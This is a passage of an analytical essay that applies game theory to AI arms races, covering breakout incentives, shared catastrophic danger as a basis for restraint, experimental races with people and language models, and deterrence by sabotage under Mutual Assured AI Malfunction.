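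How long dominance lasts can therefore matter more than how much A gains from it while it lasts. Suppose A's dominance had a 5 percent chance each year of collapsing into an ordinary race, so that it lasted 20 years on average. At δ = 0.99, even a breakout that was certain to succeed would average only 2.54, less than A would get by keeping the agreement. Patience would again give A a reason for restraint, because A would care about all the years of racing after its dominance ended. A less patient government would hardly be affected. At δ = 0.9, the chance of collapse raises the highest p at which A would keep the agreement only from 20 to 29 percent.

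A game that fails Dutta's conditions may still allow cooperation, but sufficient patience is not guaranteed to make it possible. In the AI example, A keeps the agreement when p is low enough, despite the absorbing states. Renault and Ziliotto show that a general folk theorem needs some such conditions. They construct a game with four absorbing states in which an even split between two players is an equilibrium when δ is 0.5, about 0.71, about 0.79 and so on, at values ever closer to 1. At every value in between, the second player gets nothing, so slightly more patience can destroy cooperation. The example is delicate, though, because the even split becomes possible at every δ if the players can watch a coin toss and coordinate on the result.

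More frequent rounds may not help much either. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) studies games in which the rounds become shorter but the state changes no faster in calendar time. The starting state can then keep affecting payoffs however short the rounds are. In the AI example, if A's yearly δ is 0.8, moving from yearly to quarterly rounds would raise the highest p that A can resist from 17 to 21 percent. The ceiling would still be 22 percent, unless B's quicker reaction also made the breakout less likely to succeed.

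### A lead that grows a little each year

A breakout can take several years to succeed or fail. Suppose B starts racing as soon as A has cheated, but A's lead keeps growing, so that A gets 1 in the first year of retaliation, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. Under the agreement A would have got 3 every year, so it gets 2 less in the first year and 1 less in the second. In the third year it gets the same, and from the fourth year on it gets more each year than if it had never cheated.

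At δ = 0.8, where the agreement is worth 15, whether the threat works depends on where A's payoff stops growing. If it levels off at 3, cheating is worth 14.8 and the threat just works. If it levels off at 4, cheating is worth 16.8 and the threat fails. If it continues to 10, cheating is worth 22.9. B's threat can therefore fail even if A never becomes able to dominate B, provided A's lead settles at a level that gives A somewhat more than restraint would.

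B would also find it hard to tell when its threat had stopped working, because each year of the race would look much like the one before. Aschenbrenner expects a limited period before the leader has "irreversibly pulled away", and thinks the others will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters during that time.

### What formal models of the race have found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to a single prize. Each team has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of ability and speed builds the first AI. The more safety that team gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

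Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and differences in ability can be as large as differences in safety. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, and 67 percent if both know both abilities. With five teams that know no one's ability, including their own, it is 80 percent. If the two uninformed teams mind each other's success only half as much, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

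The model by Armstrong and his colleagues is mainly of historical interest here. Its teams choose only once, so none can retaliate, and Armstrong and his colleagues assume the first AI will be so powerful that finishing first is what matters. They show how this encourages teams to cut corners on safety, but they don't examine whether a threat of retaliation could stop them.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a form of retaliation. It simulates a population of 100 players who race in pairs through a series of development steps, with a small benefit at each step and a very large prize at the end. Some players always take safety precautions. Others never do, which makes them faster but risks a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third group, the retaliators, starts safely and then copies what the other player did in the previous round. Players tend to imitate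 strategies that do well.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the gains along the way. If careless players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, everyone would be better off with universal safety once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent. But carelessness spreads through the population unless the risk exceeds 78 percent. Two players of the same type split the prize, while a careless player takes all of it from a safe one. Careless players also reach the prize sooner. Against an even mix of opponents, carelessness therefore does better unless the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), which is 78 percent.

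Adding players who retaliate did not change these thresholds. A retaliator that switches to careless development after the first round is already behind, so an opponent moving at the same speed reaches the prize first. With a million steps to go, the gains along the way outweighed the prize, and safe and retaliating players did well. Retaliators did better than always-safe players if careless development was unlikely to be exposed, and worse if exposure was likely. Han and colleagues modelled safety precautions rather than compliance with a treaty, but their result is close to what Aschenbrenner and the others would predict, which is that reciprocity works only while the prize is distant.

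*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, is the closest test of the argument. It models two countries that choose in each round between normal and accelerated AI development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks, has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI.

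They find that grim trigger can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round and mutual restraint yields higher payoffs than mutual acceleration until it does. The AI example can supply the payoffs for the rounds before AGI arrives. Suppose also that being first to AGI is worth 100 more than being second, that a country accelerating alone has a 75 percent chance of being first, and that acceleration adds no danger. The threat of retaliation then works if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year but fails if the chance is 30 percent.

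This is more favorable to restraint than the breakout argument, largely because of how the model treats a head start. The cheater has better odds only in the round when it cheats. Once the other country accelerates too, each again has an even chance of being first, as though the cheater had gained no ground. Abraham and colleagues therefore show that retaliation can work before a decisive event if the other side can catch up immediately. Shulman, Armstrong and Aschenbrenner worry about a cheater whose lead persists and grows.

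*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, followed by repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. The final version includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, and only these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation.

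Repetition made matters worse, which is surprising given the folk theorem. The order in which Root introduces the complications suggests an explanation. If the repeated game already includes wonder weapons, one side can win an advantage that the other cannot reverse in later rounds, and more rounds give each side more chances to win it.

### How much depends on p, and on when the punishment comes

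The argument is strongest when a breakout is very likely to succeed, and its proponents tend to write as if success were very likely. Aschenbrenner says a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", although his case against arms control depends on a lead of mere months being decisive. Whether p is anywhere near 2/9 is a separate question about AI research and military power. Someone who puts p at 5 percent could still accept the argument, but only if they valued dominance at 41 a year or more, nearly 14 times as much as restraint, and it is not obvious that any government would.

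The parties can also raise the threshold, p*. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that all powers might agree to share the benefits of AI. If sharing raised the value of restraint from 3 to 4 a year, p* would rise from 22 to 33 percent.

Retaliation can also still deter some cheating, because a cheater whose breakout fails can be punished. The formula assumes that failure leads only to ordinary racing, worth 1 a year. If failure instead led both sides to break off all relations permanently, which was worth −2 a year to each in an earlier version of the example, the threshold would become (3 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 42 percent. A cheater that was unsure of winning would then have more to lose. But B could still do nothing to a cheater that had won, so the threat would make no difference if success were certain.

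The derivation also treats p as fixed, with B responding only after the breakout has succeeded or failed. In practice, p would depend partly on what B does. If B noticed the breakout early and resumed racing at once, A might never get far enough ahead, and sabotage could have the same effect. Suppose a breakout has a 40 percent chance of succeeding if B does nothing until it is over. At δ = 0.95, A would keep the agreement if it expected B's early response to halve that chance. An early response can work without a later round in which to punish A, but B has to discover the breakout in time to affect the result.

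## The case that shared danger can sustain restraint

A breakout might produce AI that nobody can control, including its developer. Several writers argue that this danger can hold rivals to a restraint agreement even where retaliation cannot, because a cheater would risk its own survival. How great the danger must be depends mainly on how bad a disaster seems compared with dominance, and on whether each side believes the other fears disaster too.

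### How much danger cancels the prize

In the running example, a decisive breakout gives A a payoff of W = 10 in every later year. Suppose now that a decisive breakout ends in disaster with probability d, and that A considers disaster as bad as dominance is good, so that it counts as −10 a year. On average, a decisive breakout is then worth

10(1 − d) − 10d = 10 − 20d.

When d is 0.35, this comes to 3 a year, exactly what A gets from restraint. At that level of danger or above, a patient A has no reason to break out even if it is certain to succeed. Less danger is enough if success is uncertain. Replacing W with 10 − 20d in the earlier formula gives a threshold probability of

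p* = (3 − 1)/(10 − 20d − 1) = 2/(9 − 20d).

| Chance that a decisive breakout ends in disaster (d) | Highest p at which a very patient A keeps the agreement | Highest p at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 75% |

The figures for δ = 0.8 are lower because A still gets 5 in the year of the breakout, and a less patient player cares more about that year. If A is certain to succeed, deterring it at δ = 0.8 takes a d of 0.375.

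Fear of disaster and the threat of retaliation therefore deter different kinds of cheating. A still gains by racing for an ordinary lead, which risks no disaster in this example, but the threat of retaliation can deter this if δ is at least 0.5. Retaliation is useless once a breakout has succeeded, but fear of disaster deters A before it starts one, without any action by B.

The figure of 0.35 depends heavily on how A rates a disaster. If A thought disaster nine times as bad as dominance is good, a d of 0.07 would be enough to deter it from breaking out. If A thought disaster no worse than domination by its rival, which counts as 0 in the example, d would have to be at least 0.70. A larger prize also raises the threshold. If dominance were worth 50 a year and disaster still −10, a sure winner would break out unless d was at least 0.78.

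A disaster caused by B would also hurt A, so the same danger gives A more reason to fear B's cheating. At δ = 0.9 and d = 0.35, if A is sure that B will never break out, it keeps the agreement as long as p is no higher than 89 percent. If A sees a 2 percent chance each year that B will break out decisively, that limit falls to 34 percent. This calculation assumes, as before, that A ends the threat from B by returning to the race. The assumption is less plausible when the threat is an out-of-control AI, because A cannot protect itself from B's mistakes by developing faster.

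### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses a one-round game to argue that shared danger can sustain restraint. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get nothing. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains as much as the other side loses. If the builder loses control, both sides suffer a disaster. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the outcome then depends only on whether the winner keeps control of its AI.

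Let W again be the value of winning and X the size of the loss in a disaster. When the other side holds back, building is worth (1 − d)W − dX, and holding back is worth 0. Holding back is therefore better if

d > W/(W + X).

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the chance of disaster must exceed 50 percent for deterrence to work. The threshold falls to 10 percent if the disaster would be 9 times as bad as winning would be good, and to 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence needs a chance of disaster "well north of 50%" is therefore roughly right only for someone who thinks the two outcomes are about equally large.

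Above the crossover point, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to build if the other builds. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. In principle, a treaty between two sides that trust each other then needs no enforcement.

The crossover is 50 percent in this game and 35 percent in the running example, even though disaster is as bad as winning is good in both. The crossovers differ because restraint is worth 0 in this game and 3 in the running example. An agreement that leaves both sides with useful AI can therefore hold at a lower perceived risk of disaster than a complete ban could.

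The post also points out that the harm from losing the race does not affect the crossover, since a side that knows its rival will hold back need not worry about losing. In practice, neither side knows this. Suppose W, X and the harm from losing are all 10, and the danger is 60 percent. A should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that B will build is less than one in three. If the harm from losing were 30, that threshold would fall to one in five. The game would still be a stag hunt, but holding back would require more trust.

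### A race whose assumptions defeat it

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* by accepting the assumptions that advocates of racing make. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions a race threatens the survival of the states that enter it.

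Their argument about losing control of the AI bears most directly on the example. A state gains a decisive advantage only if its AI improves so quickly that no rival can keep up. Such rapid improvement also makes control hardest, because researchers would have very little time to check whether methods that worked on one system still work on a far stronger one. A race makes this worse by moving people and computing power from safety work to capability. So p and d tend to rise together. If A is patient and gives its breakout a 25 percent chance of success, a d of 5 percent is enough to deter it. If it gives the breakout a 50 percent chance, deterring it takes a d of 25 percent. If whatever raised p from 25 to 50 percent also raised d by 20 points, A would be no more tempted than before.

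Nobody knows whether p and d rise together that closely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and argue only that it is more likely if AI can yield a decisive advantage than if it cannot. A developer could also have reason to believe that it had solved alignment and its rival had not, in which case it would estimate a high p and a low d.

Katzke and Futerman also describe the danger of war. A nuclear-armed state that expected a rival's AI to make its deterrent useless might attack the rival's data centers before that happened, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They cite a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly resorted to direct military conflict. They see no safe way for the leader to avoid such an attack. A rival that didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, and an effort on that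 scale would be very hard to keep secret. A rival that expected to win would not attack, but it would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

They also warn that whoever controlled the AI would gain as much power over their own country as the country gained over its rivals. That would make a coup far easier, and liberal democracy might not survive an American victory. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it is a weaker reason to expect restraint, because the few people who would hold that power may be the ones deciding whether to race.

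Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which would make holding back the better response to a rival that races.) With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could work, and that an agreement would need little enforcement beyond the prospect of the conflict that a race would bring.

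Their other example is less encouraging. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The government also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. If it cares only about its survival, it will build. Shared danger does not restrain it, because it fears its rival more than its own project. Inspections could change its decision if they lowered its estimate for China below 10 percent.

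Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets, a trade-off that Katzke and Futerman take from a study of arms control by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence could manage this, because a superintelligence project would need enormous new data centers that satellites could see and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They admit that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power. A breakout through automated AI research might be much harder to recognize, since a company could attempt one in the data centers it already uses for ordinary business.

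### Those who think the danger small

The obvious objection is that shared danger restrains only those who believe in it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concedes in a footnote that anyone whose own estimates of the danger fall below the crossover still faces a prisoner's dilemma. If such a player also thinks the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, it may prefer racing over mutual restraint from the start, as in Oye's Deadlock.

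The post argues that the leading decision-makers are above the crossover. Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. But in the post's game, 10 percent is enough only if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. In the running example, it would have to be at least six times as bad to deter an A certain of success. With the original payoff of −10, a 10 percent danger raises p* only from 22 to 29 percent.

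A reader of the post objects that people in power may have a personal reason to take the risk. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see it as the difference between dying in a few decades and living almost indefinitely, and may accept a moderate chance of disaster to get it. The post's author replies that government officials probably don't think this way yet, although the heads of AI companies might.

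Restraint based on fear also fails if even one party is unafraid. Those who model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, such as Abraham and colleagues, may therefore be right about some governments even if the danger is real.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

In the games so far, the danger is a single gamble. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which the danger builds up gradually and both sides can change speed at any time.

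Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disaster, can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold, and it continues while that firm remains above the threshold, even if both firms pause.

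Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Pacing means both develop at speed g and stay exactly at the threshold.

Suppose that a year at full speed adds about 30 percent to a firm's own profit and takes about 10 percent from its rival's (α = 0.3 and β = 0.1), and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5). If both race, each firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year. If both pace, it grows by 10 percent. Racing together therefore gains each firm an extra 10 percent a year, which is worth the risk only if the hazard is below 10 percent a year. In general, this cutoff is

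(1 − g)(α − β).

Now consider a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader is at the threshold, it can avoid all danger for a while by slowing to speed g, because the more capable firm determines the hazard. Slowing down costs it half of its own 30 percent growth, or 15 percent a year. The rival's progress costs it the same either way. The leader therefore gains by slowing, at least briefly, if the hazard is above

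(1 − g)α.

In both cases, the relevant hazard is what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. If the hazard grows during the race, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing one. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
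| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 10% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 15% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 15% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

These results are for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on who cheated in the past. Pacing can therefore survive without any punishment. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. If the leader is not too far above the threshold, it may slow down or stop, giving up its advantage because both firms will pace safely once they are level.

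Permanent pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff because either firm can race forever and get at least the payoff of mutual racing, whatever its rival does. Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then starts racing again once the rival has caught up. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout, which is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race. The game in this middle range is a stag hunt. The range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

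Faster safety research helps sustain restraint in this model. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 6 percent, because pacing firms would then advance almost as quickly as racing ones. But if the danger starts at zero and grows steadily, and slowly enough, with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost at full speed.

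Patience also helps if the danger increases as the race goes on, because a patient firm cares more about the later years, when the chance of losing everything is higher. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs. In the previous section's breakout example, by contrast, patience stopped helping because the prize for breaking out was permanent.

An agreement may also come too late. If two evenly matched firms are far enough above the threshold of what they can safely control, stopping until safety catches up would mean a long period without growth, with the danger continuing for most of it. Both firms would then prefer to keep racing, so fear of disaster is least useful as a restraint at that point.

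### When grim trigger works against a shared danger

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms respond to past behavior, which restores the threat of retaliation. For this result they allow a much wider range of profit functions. They require that a firm's own development always raises its profit by at least the proportional rate α, that its rival's development never helps the firm, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

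Under these conditions, two firms that start level at the safety threshold can pace permanently in a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability level they will pass, each would get at least as much from pacing forever as from mutual racing forever. When this condition holds, grim trigger is enough to keep both firms pacing.

If mutual racing were better for a firm than pacing at some point, the firm could start racing then and guarantee itself at least the racing payoff, so no threat could keep it pacing. If pacing is better at every point, the threat of a race deters cheating, because a race is the worst outcome that either firm can be held to in equilibrium. The proof compares only pacing with racing, which correspond to R and P in the running example, and does not use T. In the ordinary repeated game, A needed a δ of at least 0.5 to resist cheating because it received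 T for a full year before B responded. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see each other's progress and respond immediately, and pacing becomes harder to sustain if they don't.

The limit on the hazard keeps the threat of a race believable. If racing became too dangerous, a firm might prefer to slow down even after its rival had cheated, and the rival would know this. A more dangerous race is therefore a better punishment only up to a point. In Fudenberg and Koh's original model, however, pacing remains an equilibrium even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, where it does not depend on the threat of a permanent race.

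Firms that respond to each other's past behavior can also sustain other arrangements. If the hazard is in the middle range and profits grow quickly enough relative to the discount rate, the firms may do better by taking turns to develop at speed, with long delays between turns, than by pacing. Both firms then earn more than on the safe path, but they expose everyone else to the danger. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, the only subgame perfect outcome from a tie at the threshold is perpetual racing.

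Under some conditions, a firm can protect itself by stopping alone. Its rival then becomes the leader, controls how far AI goes beyond the threshold, and has its own profits to protect. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the probability of a disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is higher than α. This offers some reassurance to a firm worried about stopping first, but only if the firm that overtakes it fears the same disaster.

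### A leader that never eliminates its rival

Fudenberg and Koh's model is not a direct answer to the argument about decisive strategic advantage, because the leader never eliminates its rival. The leader earns higher profits, but the follower continues to earn, develop and respond. Both firms also have the same top speed, so the lead stays constant when both race. In a breakout, the lead would instead grow until the follower could no longer respond.

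If a firm could also win permanent dominance by racing, racing would be worth more than it is in their model, and the hazard would have to be greater to make pacing attractive. The running example gives a rough sense of the difference. If there is no chance of a decisive breakout, A keeps the agreement at any d, provided it is patient enough. If a breakout is certain to succeed, A keeps the agreement only if d is at least 0.35. Root's model for RAND, which includes both "wonder weapons" and shared dangers, supports the same conclusion.

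The model also simplifies the safety threshold by assuming that it rises at a fixed speed, however fast the firms develop, and that both firms know where it is. But Amodei's case for pacing in 2026 rested partly on the idea that safety researchers learn more from capable models than from weak ones. If so, the threshold's speed, g, would depend on capability, and a pause at the wrong point could slow safety research as well. Two firms might also sincerely disagree about whether they were above the threshold.

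The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its firms care about a disaster only for ending their profits. Real owners and employees could also lose their lives and families. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. They think the results may apply to the United States and China as well. Governments might care more than companies about a disaster that killed their citizens, but they might also care more about falling behind.

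### What people do in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how danger affects racing. The researchers recruited 471 people for an online experiment, which 340 completed, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

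Unsafe development also paid more in every round. Each player earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

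From the second round on, players made the unsafe choice 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the two higher risks, and found no significant difference between them. People who preferred safer gambles in a separate task did not behave more safely in the race.

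The opponent's previous move best predicted a player's behavior. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were ahead tended to be safer, at least when both had been safe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses, so they are less secure than a confirmed prediction. They do fit with how people reciprocate in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

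The rules may explain why raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent made so little difference. In a nine-round race between two players who are always safe, each gets 59 units. If one makes a single unsafe move and the other stays safe, the first finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Because the danger rose with each unsafe choice, that player's chance of a setback would be only 10 percent even in the 90 percent group, and the player could expect about 99 units. A player who was behind and expected to remain so had no risk of a setback, because only winners could suffer one.

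Participants made unsafe choices less often at 60 and 90 percent than at 10 percent, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of the people in it were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe choices was significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

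### What language models do in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. People made the unsafe choice 56 percent of the time over the same rounds.

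The models also responded very differently to the level of risk. The figures below are rounded to whole numbers. They cover whole races for the five models with published rates at each risk level, but exclude the first round for people.

| Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
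| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply. It was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The Gemini models also became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no clear trend. Each figure for a model in the table comes from only ten races.

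The instructions affected the models' choices much more than the game itself did. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as tolerant of risk instead of cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behavior in the race is therefore poor evidence of any stable attitude to danger.

Pham and colleagues also doubt that a model understands the game just because it makes a sensible-looking move. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison did not include Qwen2.5-7B and may have understood the game better.

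In both experiments, the danger falls only on the player who was unsafe and won, so the only reason to fear an opponent's recklessness is that one might lose the prize. The results provide some evidence of how people and models respond to competition and private risk, but little evidence of whether a shared danger would restrain them. A direct test would need a race in which one player's unsafe choices could wipe out the earnings of both.

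## The case for stopping a breakout before it succeeds

If nobody can punish a breakout that has succeeded, enforcement has to work while the breakout is still under way. Several writers therefore look to preventive sabotage, disabling a rival's AI project before it yields a decisive strategic advantage. In the running example, sabotage lowers p, the chance that A's breakout succeeds, instead of punishing A afterward. The main difficulty is that B might not go through with it, since attacking data centers in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

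### Denial instead of punishment

During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. A state that threatens to destroy the cities of anyone who destroys its own relies on punishment. The attack might succeed, but the attacker would regret it. A state that fortifies its border so that attackers expect to fail relies on denial. The threat to resume an AI race deters by punishment, while the ability to wreck a rival's project deters mostly by denial.

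Suppose B has a chance s of stopping a breakout that would otherwise succeed with probability p, and that a breakout B has stopped leaves both sides in an ordinary race. A's real chance of success is then p(1 − s). A keeps the agreement if this is no higher than the threshold p*, or in other words if

s ≥ 1 − p*/p.

| Chance that the breakout succeeds if B does nothing (p) | Chance of stopping it that B needs if A is very patient | Chance B needs at δ = 0.8 |
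|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 75% | 70% | 78% |
| 100% | 78% | 83% |

Unlike retaliation, sabotage can deter even an A that would otherwise be certain to win. But B has to notice the breakout, decide to act and then succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance, B stops the breakout 73 percent of the time, which is slightly too rarely to deter such an A if it is very patient. The damage from sabotage also punishes A, which slightly lowers the success rate B needs. If A's ruined data centers left it with 0 a year instead of 1, a 70 percent chance of stopping the breakout would be enough.

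### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang gave this position its best-known form in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to meet any state's bid for sole dominance in AI with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). In their view AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the great powers are already in this situation whether or not they have noticed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that they make two separate claims: that MAIM is what will happen by default, and that governments should try to make it more stable. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

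MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state carries out its nuclear threat after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to sabotage its rival before suffering any harm, based on a forecast of what the rival's computers will soon be able to do.

Delaney lists possible attacks in order of increasing severity. The list begins with cyberattacks on training runs and untraceable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data center's fiber-optic cables. It then moves to assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes. It ends with tactical nuclear strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the later methods than the earlier ones.

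The hope is that both sides advance slowly together, with neither trying to get far ahead because the other would stop it. The side doing the sabotage would have to hold back too. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably be willing to accept limits on its own AI.

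### Would China attack, and would the United States give way?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although he notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

The argument first requires that China expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts the chance that China expects this at about 70 percent. He thinks Chinese intelligence agencies would follow American progress closely, but Chinese officials may still struggle to take talk of total dominance seriously. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also trust its nuclear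 weapons to protect it whatever happens.

If China does expect this, Delaney estimates about a 60 percent chance that it would be willing to attack and do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. States will take large risks to keep their sovereignty, but China might instead count on catching up, perhaps by stealing the American models.

China may also find it hard to say when an American project has gone too far. A nuclear strike is a single event, while an American company could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no one step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for NATO countries to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would. China could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would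 show what it wouldn't tolerate and leave time to negotiate. But if the breakout took only a few months, a saboteur that escalated one cautious step at a time might run out of time before doing serious damage.

The remaining premise, which Delaney also puts at about 60 percent, is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that the country could achieve most of its aims if China survived as a great power. Yet giving in to sabotage might look weak, and those who wanted to fight could win the argument in Washington. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

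The United States might also refuse to give way if its developers could keep working through the attacks by moving underground or spreading their work over many locations. Delaney answers that AI computing is still very concentrated and easy to hit, and that protecting it in these ways would take time and money while China caught up. He adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the American military might then not dare to rely on them. Finally, he argues that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set AI development back by years wherever the data centers were. But they would also ruin the power grid of a nuclear-armed country, and few governments would believe a threat to do that over a training run.

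Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will slow AI development by at least six months. He treats the premises as largely independent but acknowledges that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

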